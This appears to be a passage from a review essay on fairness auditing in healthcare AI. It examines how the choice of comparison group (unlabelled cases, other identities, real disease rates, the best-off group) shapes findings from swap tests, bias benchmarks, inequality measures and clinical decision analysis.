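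*Representational ethical model calibration* (Carruthers, Straw and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a computer to find groups of people in the data who resemble one another in many respects at once, then comparing the model's errors across these groups instead of relying on familiar categories. Familiar categories can hide a problem. If a model works unusually well for young women and unusually badly for old women, its overall results for women may match those for men.

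The team tested this on UK Biobank data, training a model on 150,000 records and checking it on another 50,000. The model predicted HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, from characteristics such as age, smoking, weight and deprivation. The table shows its errors on the 50,000 records, scaled to allow for groups in which blood sugar varies more. Lower figures are better.

| Comparison | Lower error | Higher error |
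|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 0.151 | Men, 0.187 |
| Smoking | Non-smokers, 0.161 | Smokers, 0.177 |
| Deprivation | Less deprived, 0.158 | More deprived, 0.185 |

To find less obvious groups, Carruthers and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each person's record into a few numbers and reconstruct the record from them. They used two numbers per person, which placed people with similar records close together on a two-dimensional map. A second program then divided the map into 50 groups. The model's errors varied more widely across these groups than between men and women or between smokers and non-smokers.

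Some of that extra variation is to be expected, because dividing the same people into 50 groups instead of two tends to produce more extreme results, as Lum and colleagues showed for other measures. The groups were also poorly separated, and Carruthers and colleagues say their method does not guarantee meaningful groups. They chose 50 as a compromise between finding diverse groups and keeping enough people in each.

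Researchers using this approach still choose the reference class, though less directly, because the groups depend on which characteristics the study recorded, how far the autoencoder compresses them and how many groups the researchers ask for. Carruthers and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment with several different maps, which would at least show which findings depend on a particular grouping. A learned group may also have no simple description. A woman who knows she smokes can ask how well a model works for smokers, but she is unlikely to know that she belongs to "group 22".

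Carruthers and colleagues tried to help the badly served groups they had found by retraining the model with extra copies of records from groups with above-average errors. On the 50,000 records, the average error in those groups fell by 0.027, but it rose by 0.081 among everyone else. Inequality between the groups fell slightly on average, though not consistently across ten repetitions, and the gap between men and women persisted. The team chose this remedy just as an illustration. They think only methods that add information, such as collecting more data from badly served patients, are likely to help those patients without making predictions worse for others.

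## What is a language model compared with when it is tested on invented patients?

To test a language model for bias, auditors usually write a clinical case or borrow a published one, then give it to the model many times, changing only the patient's stated identity. Suppose the patient is 55 and has had chest pain for an hour, and the model recommends a scan more often for a man than for a woman. The symptoms are the same, so the patient's stated sex must have caused the difference.

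*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* connects this test with counterfactual fairness, which requires a model to give the same answer it would have given if the patient's identity had been different. Nobody can observe the same real patient with a different identity, but an auditor can easily rerun a model with one word changed. The test cannot show why the model responded to that word.

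There are three common references for the results. In the invented example below, the model answers each version of the chest pain case 1,000 times. The auditor also asks the model to make up patients who have the disease.

| Reference | Result | Disparity for women |
|---|---|---|
| The same case with no sex stated | Scan recommended for 60% of unlabelled patients and 48% of women | 12 points lower |
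| The same case with another identity | Scan recommended for 62% of men and 48% of women | 14 points lower |
| Real disease rates in a named country | 20% of the made-up patients are women, against 40% of real ones | 20 points too few |

None of these figures shows how many of the patients needed a scan. If doctors would scan 50%, the model is close to their judgement for women and orders too many scans for men. An auditor can avoid this problem by using cases with a known answer. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* does this with published radiology cases. It makes eight versions of each case, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and compares the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash across the versions.

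### Swapping one label for another

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the patient's identity changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites tests of emergency triage in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers from five commercial models.

Flip rates should be compared with how often a model changes its answer when the case stays the same, because language models usually answer with some randomness. If a model calls a borderline case urgent 70% of the time whatever the patient's gender, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. An auditor can find this background rate by running the identical case twice. Flip rates also don't show the direction of the change. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) therefore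 uses separate counts for children whom a model treats as less urgent than they are and children whom it treats as more urgent.

In newer models, the effect of a label can be real but very small. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* analyses 25,380 recommendations that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made from 705 dental X-rays. All three models changed some recommendations when the prompt included the patient's race or sex. For outcomes on an ordered scale, the largest effect was less than 6% of the distance between two neighbouring categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than white patients, and Asian patients a slightly better one. White patients were the reference group. If Asian patients had been the reference group instead, the same result would have been described as a slightly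 worse prognosis for white patients.

### The Mount Sinai study

In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in *Nature Medicine*. It was the largest swap test at the time. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). That is about six per combination of model, case and background. The models recommended how urgently to see the patient, which tests and treatment to give, and whether to arrange a mental health assessment. The researchers also used a control version of each case that gave no patient identity.

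UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that nine models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these were not clinically necessary. The models also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes. Adding instructions to the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of cases for one of the models, GPT-4o.

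As with false positives, a higher rate is not always an advantage, so it is hard to say which groups the models favoured.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that LGBTQIA+ subgroups received recommendations for mental health assessments six to seven times as often as other groups. A multiple like this depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose doctors would refer 5 patients in 100, and a model refers 10 when the case states no identity and 30 when it describes the patient as gay. The model refers gay patients six times as often as doctors would, but three times as often as it refers unlabelled patients. Comparison with the doctors shows that 25 of the 30 referrals are unnecessary, and comparison with unlabelled patients shows that the label adds 20 of those 25.

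All nine models date from before April 2025, so the study's figures do not describe the models that hospitals can buy now.

### Invented patients and real disease rates

The third reference in the table, real disease rates, is for models that invent patients, for example to train medical students. Suppose that 60% of people with a disease are women. A model that writes 60 women among 100 patients with the disease matches the real rate but misses a 50:50 standard by 10 points. Students learning who gets the disease need the real rate, but a developer who wants to measure a diagnostic tool's accuracy equally precisely in both sexes needs equal numbers of women and men.

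*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) compared the race and gender of invented patients with published American figures. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to describe 1,000 patients with each of 18 diseases. GPT-4 exaggerated real differences. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but 97% of GPT-4's patients with sarcoidosis were Black and 81% were Black women. COVID-19 and colon cancer affect men and women about equally, but most of the patients it described with these diseases were men. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them among patients with hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

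Asking GPT-4 to consider how common each disease was in different groups made little difference. When asked to avoid bias, it generated too many women and Black patients for every disease, whatever the real rates. The instruction did not define an unbiased set of patients.

The real demographic mix of patients also varies by country. If a disease is three times as common in Black people as in everyone else, Black people will make up about 31% of patients in a country where they are 13% of the population, and about 11% where they are 4%. A model that made 31% of its invented patients Black would be accurate for the first country, but the same figure would be nearly three times the real share in the second.

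In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that work through a problem before answering. The table compares them with GPT-4.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of Black patients, median across diseases | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| Diseases with at least one racial group more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
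| Diseases with a gender more than 20 points off | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study rather than a new run with identical prompts, so small differences mean little. But the extra reasoning clearly didn't solve the problem, and Docking and colleagues suggest that it may have made the racial stereotypes worse. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included statements that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but no rates.

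These models may be writing a typical patient each time instead of a representative set. If 60% of patients are women, a woman is a sensible choice for a single example. But a model that makes that choice in each of 1,000 separate requests will write 1,000 women. Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model the cases it has already written so it can vary the next one.

A model that invents a stereotyped set of patients may still diagnose real ones correctly. Zack and colleagues tested diagnosis separately, by swapping race and gender in 19 teaching cases. In seven of them, the swap significantly changed how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. One case was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked that diagnosis first every time for white patients, but only 84% of the time for Black men and 64% of the time for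 Hispanic and Asian men. The rest of the time, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

The differences did not always favour white patients. In another case, GPT-4 was more inclined to agree that the patient was exaggerating their pain when the patient was a white man (3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5) than a Black woman (2.24).

### Is an unlabelled patient neutral?

An unlabelled case may look like a neutral reference, but a model can still respond as if the patient had a particular identity. In the chest pain example, the model recommends a scan for 62% of men, 48% of women and 60% of unlabelled patients. If it treats a share *w* of unlabelled patients as men and the rest as women, then:

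62w + 48(1 − w) = 60

This gives w = 6/7, so the model answers as if six out of seven unlabelled patients were men. Compared with the control, men therefore look almost unaffected by their label (2 points) and women look strongly affected (12 points), for the same reason that a large majority looks typical when an auditor compares it with the whole population.

The calculation does not prove that the model works this way, since the presence of a label can also affect the model's recommendation, whatever the label says. Doctors normally begin a case with the patient's age and sex, so a description without them is unusual. If the model had recommended a scan for 70% of unlabelled patients, more than for either men or women, no mixture of the two rates could explain the result.

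Zack and colleagues found direct evidence of an unstated default for country, though not for sex. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4 in effect defaulted to the United States, inventing patients similar to those it produced when the prompt mentioned that country. When the prompt came from "a medical educator" in Canada or Norway, the share of white patients rose substantially for most diseases.

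Removing the labels also leaves other clues in place. The cases in *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) state no race or income and differ only in how the patient tells the story. The models tested are less accurate when patients describe their illness in their own words. A case written in a doctor's prose is therefore not neutral either, because some real patients' accounts resemble that prose more closely than others do.

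Good results on cases without demographic details do not guarantee stable results when those details are included. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) found this in *HALF*, where they added the patient's gender and ethnicity to medical exam questions and scored the consistency of eight models from 0 to 1. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.81 and GPT-4.1 only 0.36.

An unlabelled control is still worth including, as long as the auditor reports it beside every labelled version. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) presented 100 invented emergency cases, each in a neutral form and with 33 different descriptions of the patient. Readers can then check whether the results for the neutral patient resemble those for one group in particular.

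### When the answer should change

Swap tests usually treat any change in the answer as a fault, so they work only for cases where identity should make no difference. Zack and colleagues left out cases of lower abdominal pain because the likely diagnoses differ between women and men. A model that listed the same diagnoses for both would pass a swap test and could miss an ectopic pregnancy. The auditor has to decide beforehand which differences clinical need justifies, as researchers do when they adjust a disparity.

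Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests do not address this problem. Of 37 earlier benchmarks for language models, 32 rewarded treating every group the same. Their benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and in half of them the correct answer distinguishes between two groups. For example, a clothing shop in the United States that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

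They use two measures. *Difference awareness* is the share of questions requiring a distinction in which the model picks the right group. *Contextual awareness* checks that the model does not distinguish between groups everywhere:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

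Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly does so in 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800, or 0.75. A model that always treats groups equally has a difference awareness of zero, although it would score perfectly on any swap test.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased nearly always lowered its difference awareness, and some models then gave wrong answers to factual questions they had answered correctly before. The benchmark does not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so its results show a general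 tendency but do not measure how often models make this mistake with patients.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, to decide whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. They used the half of the benchmark that concerns values. The two-step method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

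Part of this gain may come from models choosing different treatment more often. Different treatment was right in exactly half of the questions in each set, but GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in the first step for 96.7% of the questions about affirmative action and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. In two of the four sets, giving models the wrong answer to the first step had little effect on their final answers. The method changes what models do, but it is less clear that it improves their judgment of when identity matters.

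### Predicting unequal treatment and recommending it

A model may need to know that hospitals treat two groups unequally without recommending that they do so. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, test whether models keep these apart. Their benchmark has 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalised group. For each pair, the model receives a descriptive question about who is likely to get the better outcome, and a normative question about who should. The normative standard is equal treatment, which Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge is contested. They use three measures:

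- The *normative engagement rate* (NER) is the share of normative questions to which the model gives an equal answer.
- The *normative leakage rate* (NLR) is the share of descriptive questions to which it gives an equal answer.
- *Normative–descriptive separation* (NDS) is NER − NLR.

A model that always recommends equal treatment but always predicts unequal treatment has an NDS of 1. If it also always predicted equal treatment, its NDS would be 0, even though its recommendations would be just as fair by this standard.

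Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average NDS of the six models tested, 0.55. It gave equal answers to 79% of normative questions and about 24% of descriptive ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.42 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.06. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, meaning it gave equal answers more often when predicting than when deciding. The benchmark does not check whether a prediction is correct, so some of those equal predictions may have been reasonable caution.

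The scores depend heavily on the wording. In hiring and housing, the normative question ended with an instruction to select one candidate. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.02. In a simplified version of the questions, removing one word such as "likely" changed a model's average by up to 0.46.

The order of the two people also affected the results. When the models had to choose one, all six favoured whoever came first. The privileged person always came first in the main test, so Sonnet 4.6 appeared to favour privileged candidates. When Bhargava and colleagues averaged the results over both orders, all six models leaned towards the marginalised candidate in hiring. A medical test that shows a model two patients side by side would also need to average over both orders.

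None of the benchmark's six subjects is healthcare, and adapting it would take more than new examples. In hiring, two people with identical qualifications differ only in ways that should not count, but two patients with identical symptoms may have different risks of disease because of their age, sex or ancestry. A medical benchmark would therefore need two kinds of descriptive question, one about patients' risk of disease and one about the care they currently receive. A doctor may reasonably use the answer to "Which patient is more likely to have this disease?" when deciding whom to test. The answer to "Which patient is more likely to receive pain relief in an American hospital?" describes what hospitals do now and gives the doctor no reason to treat the two patients differently.

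## Which comparison is ethically right for which purpose?

Choosing a comparison usually means taking a view of what patients are owed. An auditor who compares every group with the best-off one assumes that all patients should get results as good as that group's. One who uses a fixed target assumes that patients are owed a certain standard, however well others do. An auditor who uses the average may only want to know how much the groups differ.

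Pearcy and Keppel (2002), in *What do we really mean by disparity?*, distinguish two aims in public health statistics. If the aim is equity, there is some rate that every group should attain, so statisticians should compare groups with a target or with the best group. If they only want to describe the differences between groups, they can use an average. Under either aim, they still have to explain what is unfair about a gap and decide how to weigh a small gap for many people against a large gap for a few.

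### Three ways to measure a complaint

The philosopher Larry Temkin (2001) argues in *Inequality* that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. In his view, such people have a complaint, whether or not they voice it. Cowell and Ebert (2004), in *Complaints and inequality*, set out his three main ways of measuring that complaint, which compare the person with the best-off person, with the average, or with everyone who is better off.

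Suppose four equally deserving people can expect 80, 70, 60 and 30 years of healthy life. A new treatment then gives the second person ten more years and changes nothing for the others.

| Complaints measured against | Before (80, 70, 60, 30) | After (80, 80, 60, 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-off person | 0 + 10 + 20 + 50 = 80 | 0 + 0 + 20 + 50 = 70 |
| Average (60, then 62.5) | 0 + 0 + 0 + 30 = 30 | 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 32.5 = 35 |
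| Everyone better off | 0 + 10 + 30 + 120 = 160 | 0 + 0 + 40 + 130 = 170 |

The treatment harms nobody. It reduces inequality if people compare themselves with the best-off person, but increases it on the other two measures, because the two worst-off people fall further behind the second person.

Adding up complaints treats ten complaints of one year as equal to one complaint of ten years. Temkin also considers giving extra weight to large complaints. Cowell and Ebert derive a formula for doing so, where b is the best-off person's level, x is the level of each other person, and the weights w add up to one:

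inequality = (Σ w (b − x)^e)^(1/e)

With equal weights, inequality before the treatment is 26.7 years if e is 1 and 31.6 years if e is 2. As e grows, inequality approaches 50 years, which is the worst-off person's complaint alone. In that limit, the treatment does not change inequality.

The number of people who are badly off also matters. In the next example, some people in a population of 100 have 20 fewer healthy years than the rest.

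| People worse off | Each one's distance from the average | Total distance from the average | Total distance from the best-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 95 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 95 | 1 | 95 | 1,900 |

Temkin finds some appeal in three views of when inequality is worst. In a society of 100 people, it might seem worst when 5 are badly off, because they are singled out, when 50 are, because the society is most divided, or when 95 are, because the most people have a complaint. Either a model that fails a small minority or one that fails nearly everyone could therefore be called the more unequal.

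*Measuring Inequality by Counting 'Complaints'* reports a questionnaire study in which most students' answers were consistent with comparing people to the average and giving larger complaints more weight. This is evidence of what people find intuitive, but not of what patients are owed.

Temkin holds that complaints about inequality belong to individuals. He notes that some white people are much worse off than some Black people, and he thinks groups matter mainly for political and practical reasons. A fairness audit compares group averages, so it cannot detect most of the inequality that concerns him. O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that we must explain why inequality is bad before we can say whom a principle of equality should cover. If the concern is racial discrimination, for example, comparing racial groups makes sense.

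### Equality, priority and a sufficient minimum

In this example, which uses invented figures, a hospital can choose between three versions of a diagnostic model. Groups A and B have equal numbers of patients with the disease.

| | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 95% | 80% |
| Version 2 | 90% | 82% |
| Version 3 | 79% | 79% |

Someone who cared only about equality would choose version 3, and someone who cared only about the number of cases detected would choose version 1. *Prioritarians*, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, would prefer version 2 to version 1 if a detected case in B counted more than two and a half times as much as one in A, but they would never choose version 3. They would have to decide whether "worse off" means less well served by this model or worse off in life generally, which may be different groups.

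In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin uses an example to distinguish prioritarianism from egalitarianism. Many people would prefer a society where some are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 to one where some are at 20 and others at 10. The gap is 1,000 in the first society and 10 in the second. Of the two views, only egalitarianism gives a reason to regret the larger gap.

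A third view is that everyone should have enough. If enough means a sensitivity of 75%, all three versions are acceptable, and if it means 81%, only version 2 is. This test needs no comparison group if the minimum is set independently, but setting it by what most patients already receive introduces one. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, replies to the philosopher Roger Crisp, who bases a principle of this kind on compassion for people who are badly off. The usual objection is that the test ignores inequality above the minimum. A model with a sensitivity of 99% in one group and 81% in another would pass, even if the developer could easily have improved the lower figure.

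### Values built into the statistics

By using a standard measure, researchers often adopt one of these views without noticing. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) describes four hypothetical groups of equal size with smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10%. If the third group's rate rises to 40%, relative inequality increases by 11.1% when measured from the best group, but falls by 7.1% when measured from the population average, even though nobody's health has improved.

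The fall comes entirely from dividing by the population rate, which rises from 32.5% to 35%. The groups' average distance from that rate is 12.5 percentage points both before and after.

Harper and colleagues argue that measuring inequality from the average implies a willingness to reduce it by making some people less healthy. They trace the practice to economics, where a government can take income from the rich and give it to the poor. Health can't be transferred this way. Comparing with the best group mostly avoids the problem, but measured inequality can still fall if the best group gets worse. If its smoking rate doubled from 10% to 20% and nothing else changed, the other groups' average distance from it would fall from 300% of its rate to 100%.

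The choice of measure can also determine which group it is most worthwhile to help. Suppose a programme could cut smoking by ten points from the original rates in either the worst group or the second worst. An index based on average distance from the best group falls by 11.1% in both cases. The mean log deviation, which compares the logarithms of the rates, falls by 15.6% if the worst group improves and by 5.2% if the second worst does. Harper and colleagues call the mean log deviation "prioritarian". They ask researchers to explain the values behind whichever measure they use, and do not recommend any single one.

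### Making the better-served group worse off

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) objects that many methods for making models fairer work by *levelling down*, which means harming the better-served group or even every group. Version 3 of the diagnostic model, for example, has zero disparity but misses 16 more of every 100 cases in A than version 1 does, and one more in B. The paper proposes requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead.

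Egalitarians can reply that equality is not the only thing they value. Parfit (1997) calls people who care about both equality and how well off people are "pluralist egalitarians". Hausman (2014) similarly argues that someone can think inequality is bad in itself without thinking it is better, all things considered, to harm the better-off. A pluralist can say that version 3 is better than version 1 in one respect and still reject version 3.

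Another reply is that unequal performance matters because of how it came about. A developer who tests a model carefully on A and neglects B has wronged B's patients, and giving A a worse model would not remedy that. On this view, a disparity is a reason to investigate and to offer B's patients something better. A parity requirement might also push developers to collect more data from B, since they would otherwise have to sell a worse product.

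The philosopher Sune Holm uses John Broome's principle of fairness to defend parity. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, answer that Broome's principle concerns each individual's chance of a good, such as an accurate prediction, and that equal group rates do not make those chances equal. For example, a model with a sensitivity of 80% in a group might detect the disease every time in half of the patients who have it and 60% of the time in the other half.

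These replies give good reasons to measure disparities and try to reduce them. They give a hospital no reason to install version 3.

### Does everyone want the same result?

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) argue that the right fairness test depends on what patients want from the prediction. They call a decision *polar* if the same end of the prediction scale is better for every person being scored. For example, everyone waiting for a donor organ wants a high place on the list, and no parent wants a high score for the risk of child abuse. In a *non-polar* decision, an accurate prediction is best for the person. Someone deciding whether to take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, gains nothing from an estimate of heart risk that is too high or too low.

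For non-polar decisions, Paulus and Kent think it is enough for the model to be unbiased, so the auditor mainly needs to check calibration within groups. They argue that if race improves the predictions, leaving it out leads to worse decisions for everyone, and often especially for minorities, because the model then follows the majority's pattern.

In polar decisions, patients' interests conflict, so an accurate model can still be unfair. Using race to move someone down a waiting list is objectionable even if it improves the predictions. A hospital can exclude race and variables that serve only as proxies for it, or it can compare how often each group receives the benefit and adjust the results. Paulus and Kent note that there is no agreed formula for this adjustment.

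Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to choose drug doses, where accuracy matters, and to place patients on transplant lists, where a lower figure helps the patient. An accurate prediction can also be unfair in itself. If some hospitals stop treating very ill patients early, a model trained on their records will predict that such patients usually die, and its predictions may lead other doctors to stop treatment early too.

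The change in lung function equations is a harder test because it affects polar decisions in which the same person can want opposite results. Suppose a Black firefighter's lungs are normal by the race-specific equation and abnormal by GLI-Global. Under GLI-Global, he gains $4,000 a year in disability pay but loses a job that pays $60,000 (invented figures). He would want a low score for the disability claim and a high one for the job, so no single norm favours him in both decisions. His doctor, meanwhile, needs to know whether he is ill.

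Knowing which result he wants does not settle what he is owed. For the job, he and the public are owed a test of whether he can fight fires safely, and that test needs no norm population. Compensation for dust exposure at work should depend on how much lung function he has lost, so the best comparison is with his own results from before the exposure. If there are none, the assessor has to estimate them from a norm population and decide whether an employer should pay for damage that began in a polluted childhood. A welfare scheme for people who cannot work might reasonably ignore the cause of the damage. For treatment, the useful comparison is with patients whose later health is known.

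### Counting what happens to patients

Decision theory offers another approach, which is to judge a model by the benefits and harms of the decisions that follow from it. A doctor should treat patients whose risk exceeds a threshold t:

t = harm of unnecessary treatment / (harm of unnecessary treatment + benefit of needed treatment)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, t is 10%. A model's *net benefit* is the number of cases it finds minus t / (1 − t) times the number of false positives. Here, t / (1 − t) is one-ninth. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

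| | Cases found | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 180 | 70 |
| Group A, ignoring one flag in nine at random | 80 | 160 | 62 |
| Group B | 80 | 180 | 60 |
| Group B, flagging more patients | 90 | 360 | 50 |

The hospital could equalise sensitivity at 80% by ignoring some of A's flags, or at 90% by flagging more of B's patients. Ignoring flags would harm A's patients without helping B's. Flagging more of B's patients would find ten more cases but add 180 false positives. That is 18 per case, and finding a case is worth only nine false positives, so B's patients need a better model.

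Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, found something similar with models that predict heart disease and strokes to guide statin use. Training the models to perform more equally across groups typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. This result assumes that outcomes are recorded equally well in every group and that treatment is not rationed, so it does not extend to transplant lists.

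*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) applies decision theory to UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. The calculator recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter, which is uncomfortable, if the risk is at least 2%. Its first version used race, but the third replaced race with the length of the fever and any previous infections.

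The new version reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others from 44 percentage points to 14. It newly recommended catheters for 27 of the 112 Black children and withdrew the recommendation for 7. Among the 180 other children, it added 8 recommendations and withdrew 35. But the average expected outcome stayed at 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap in expected outcome between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, a change that Anderson and colleagues report as not statistically significant (p = 0.44). They conclude that fairer predictions do not necessarily lead to fairer outcomes.

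The principle is right, but the evidence for it here is weak. The change in the outcome gap is about three times its reported standard deviation, and the change in the sensitivity gap is only twice its own, though it is reported as highly significant. The outcomes are also the models' predictions, not records of what happened to the children. Anderson and colleagues value them by hospital charges, so a missed infection is costed at $1,804, which covers two emergency visits and antibiotics but not pain or kidney damage.

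Under this definition of the outcome gap, the figures mean that Black children had slightly better expected outcomes, even though the first version of the model recommended fewer catheters for them. But a group with fewer infections will tend to do better whatever the model recommends, so it would be fairer to compare each group's outcomes with the best that doctors could achieve for that group.

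### Who is the default patient?

None of these ethical views supports using white or male patients as the comparison group without saying so. Auditors who do this assume that these patients get the right amount of care, when they may be getting too much. In the earlier chest pain example, the model ordered too many scans for men, so raising women to the men's rate would have meant more unnecessary scans. Paulus and Kent give a real example, in which doctors look harder for breast and thyroid cancer in affluent communities and therefore diagnose more of it there. An auditor who took the affluent rate as the standard would conclude that too few cancers were being diagnosed in poorer communities.

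A default population can also distort the model itself. The Framingham Heart Study, which produced an influential heart risk score, recruited from a racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts. Paulus and Kent report that this can lead to over- and undertreatment of some ethnic minorities.

A fixed advantaged group is a reasonable reference when the aim is to track historical disadvantage. Someone studying the legacy of segregation in the United States wants to know whether the gap between Black and white patients has closed. Comparing Black patients with whichever group is healthiest that year may not measure that gap, because the healthiest group may not be white patients.

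Harper and colleagues show that a measure that ignores social position can miss a reversal in which group is worse off. In 1965, smoking was more common among American women with more education, and by 1983 it was more common among those with less. A measure that accounts for the order of the education groups moved from 0.07 to −0.07. A measure based on distance from the lowest rate rose by about 20% but did not show that the burden had shifted to less educated women. Using highly educated women as the comparison group in both years would have made the reversal obvious. Choosing them for their social advantage would not imply that their health was normal or ideal.

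### How courts choose a comparator

Discrimination law usually distinguishes between treating a person worse because of a characteristic such as race and applying a neutral rule that harms one group more. Paulus and Kent connect the first with preventing biased decisions about individuals and the second with reducing inequality between groups, two aims that can conflict.

A person who alleges unequal treatment usually has to point to someone outside the group in a similar situation. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires that the two cases have no material difference in circumstances, and it allows a hypothetical comparator if no real one exists. This resembles a swap test on a language model, which raises the same problem of deciding which differences are material. Sometimes there is no suitable comparator. In 1994 the European Court of Justice refused to compare a pregnant worker with a man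 absent through illness, because pregnancy is not an illness.

When the complaint is about a whole group, a court has to choose a comparison population. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a school district near St Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the surrounding county and the city combined, but 5.7% without the city. The district would have been expected to hire about 62 Black teachers at the first rate and 23 at the second. A shortfall of 47 was far too large to be chance, but a shortfall of 8 might have been. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which labour market was the right comparison.

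## How can a healthcare model's reference population be stated and checked?

Many published studies of clinical prediction models never compare groups of patients, so their authors do not have to choose a comparison group. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 45 widely cited papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. None used a fairness metric, a standard measure of how a model's results differ between groups. Some compared a general measure of accuracy between sexes or racial groups, but they rarely discussed whether the differences were fair.

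Only 24 of the 45 papers had data on race or ethnicity. Seven of the 12 COVID-19 papers on the general population had none. Three of the seven cited a lack of diverse data, one assumed everyone was white, and three gave no explanation. Rountree and colleagues also object that in 18 of the 24 papers, more than half of the participants came from one racial or ethnic group. This is weaker evidence of a problem, since in many countries a representative sample would also have a majority group. The number of people in the smaller groups matters more. One of the studies used over nine million records, so even a group making up 1% of them would have had about 90,000 people.

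The review covers influential papers published up to November 2023, so it may not describe what researchers do now. But reviews of narrower fields have found similar gaps:

- In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 8 of 121 studies reported results for different groups or tried to reduce bias. Another 8 acknowledged possible disparities without measuring them, and 105 did not mention equity.
- In *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a review of nine studies of models that read breast cancer pathology reports, one study fully described its approach to fairness and six did not cover it.
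- Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, cite a review in which 5% of studies that used machine learning to identify patients' conditions from health records assessed fairness.
- Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, looked at four common models of hospital readmission. No validation study compared their performance for Black and white patients or for richer and poorer ones.

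These figures measure how often researchers examined fairness, not how often they named a comparison group or gave a reason for choosing it. In the social science journals that Johfre and Freese searched, half of the tables on race did not name the comparison group.

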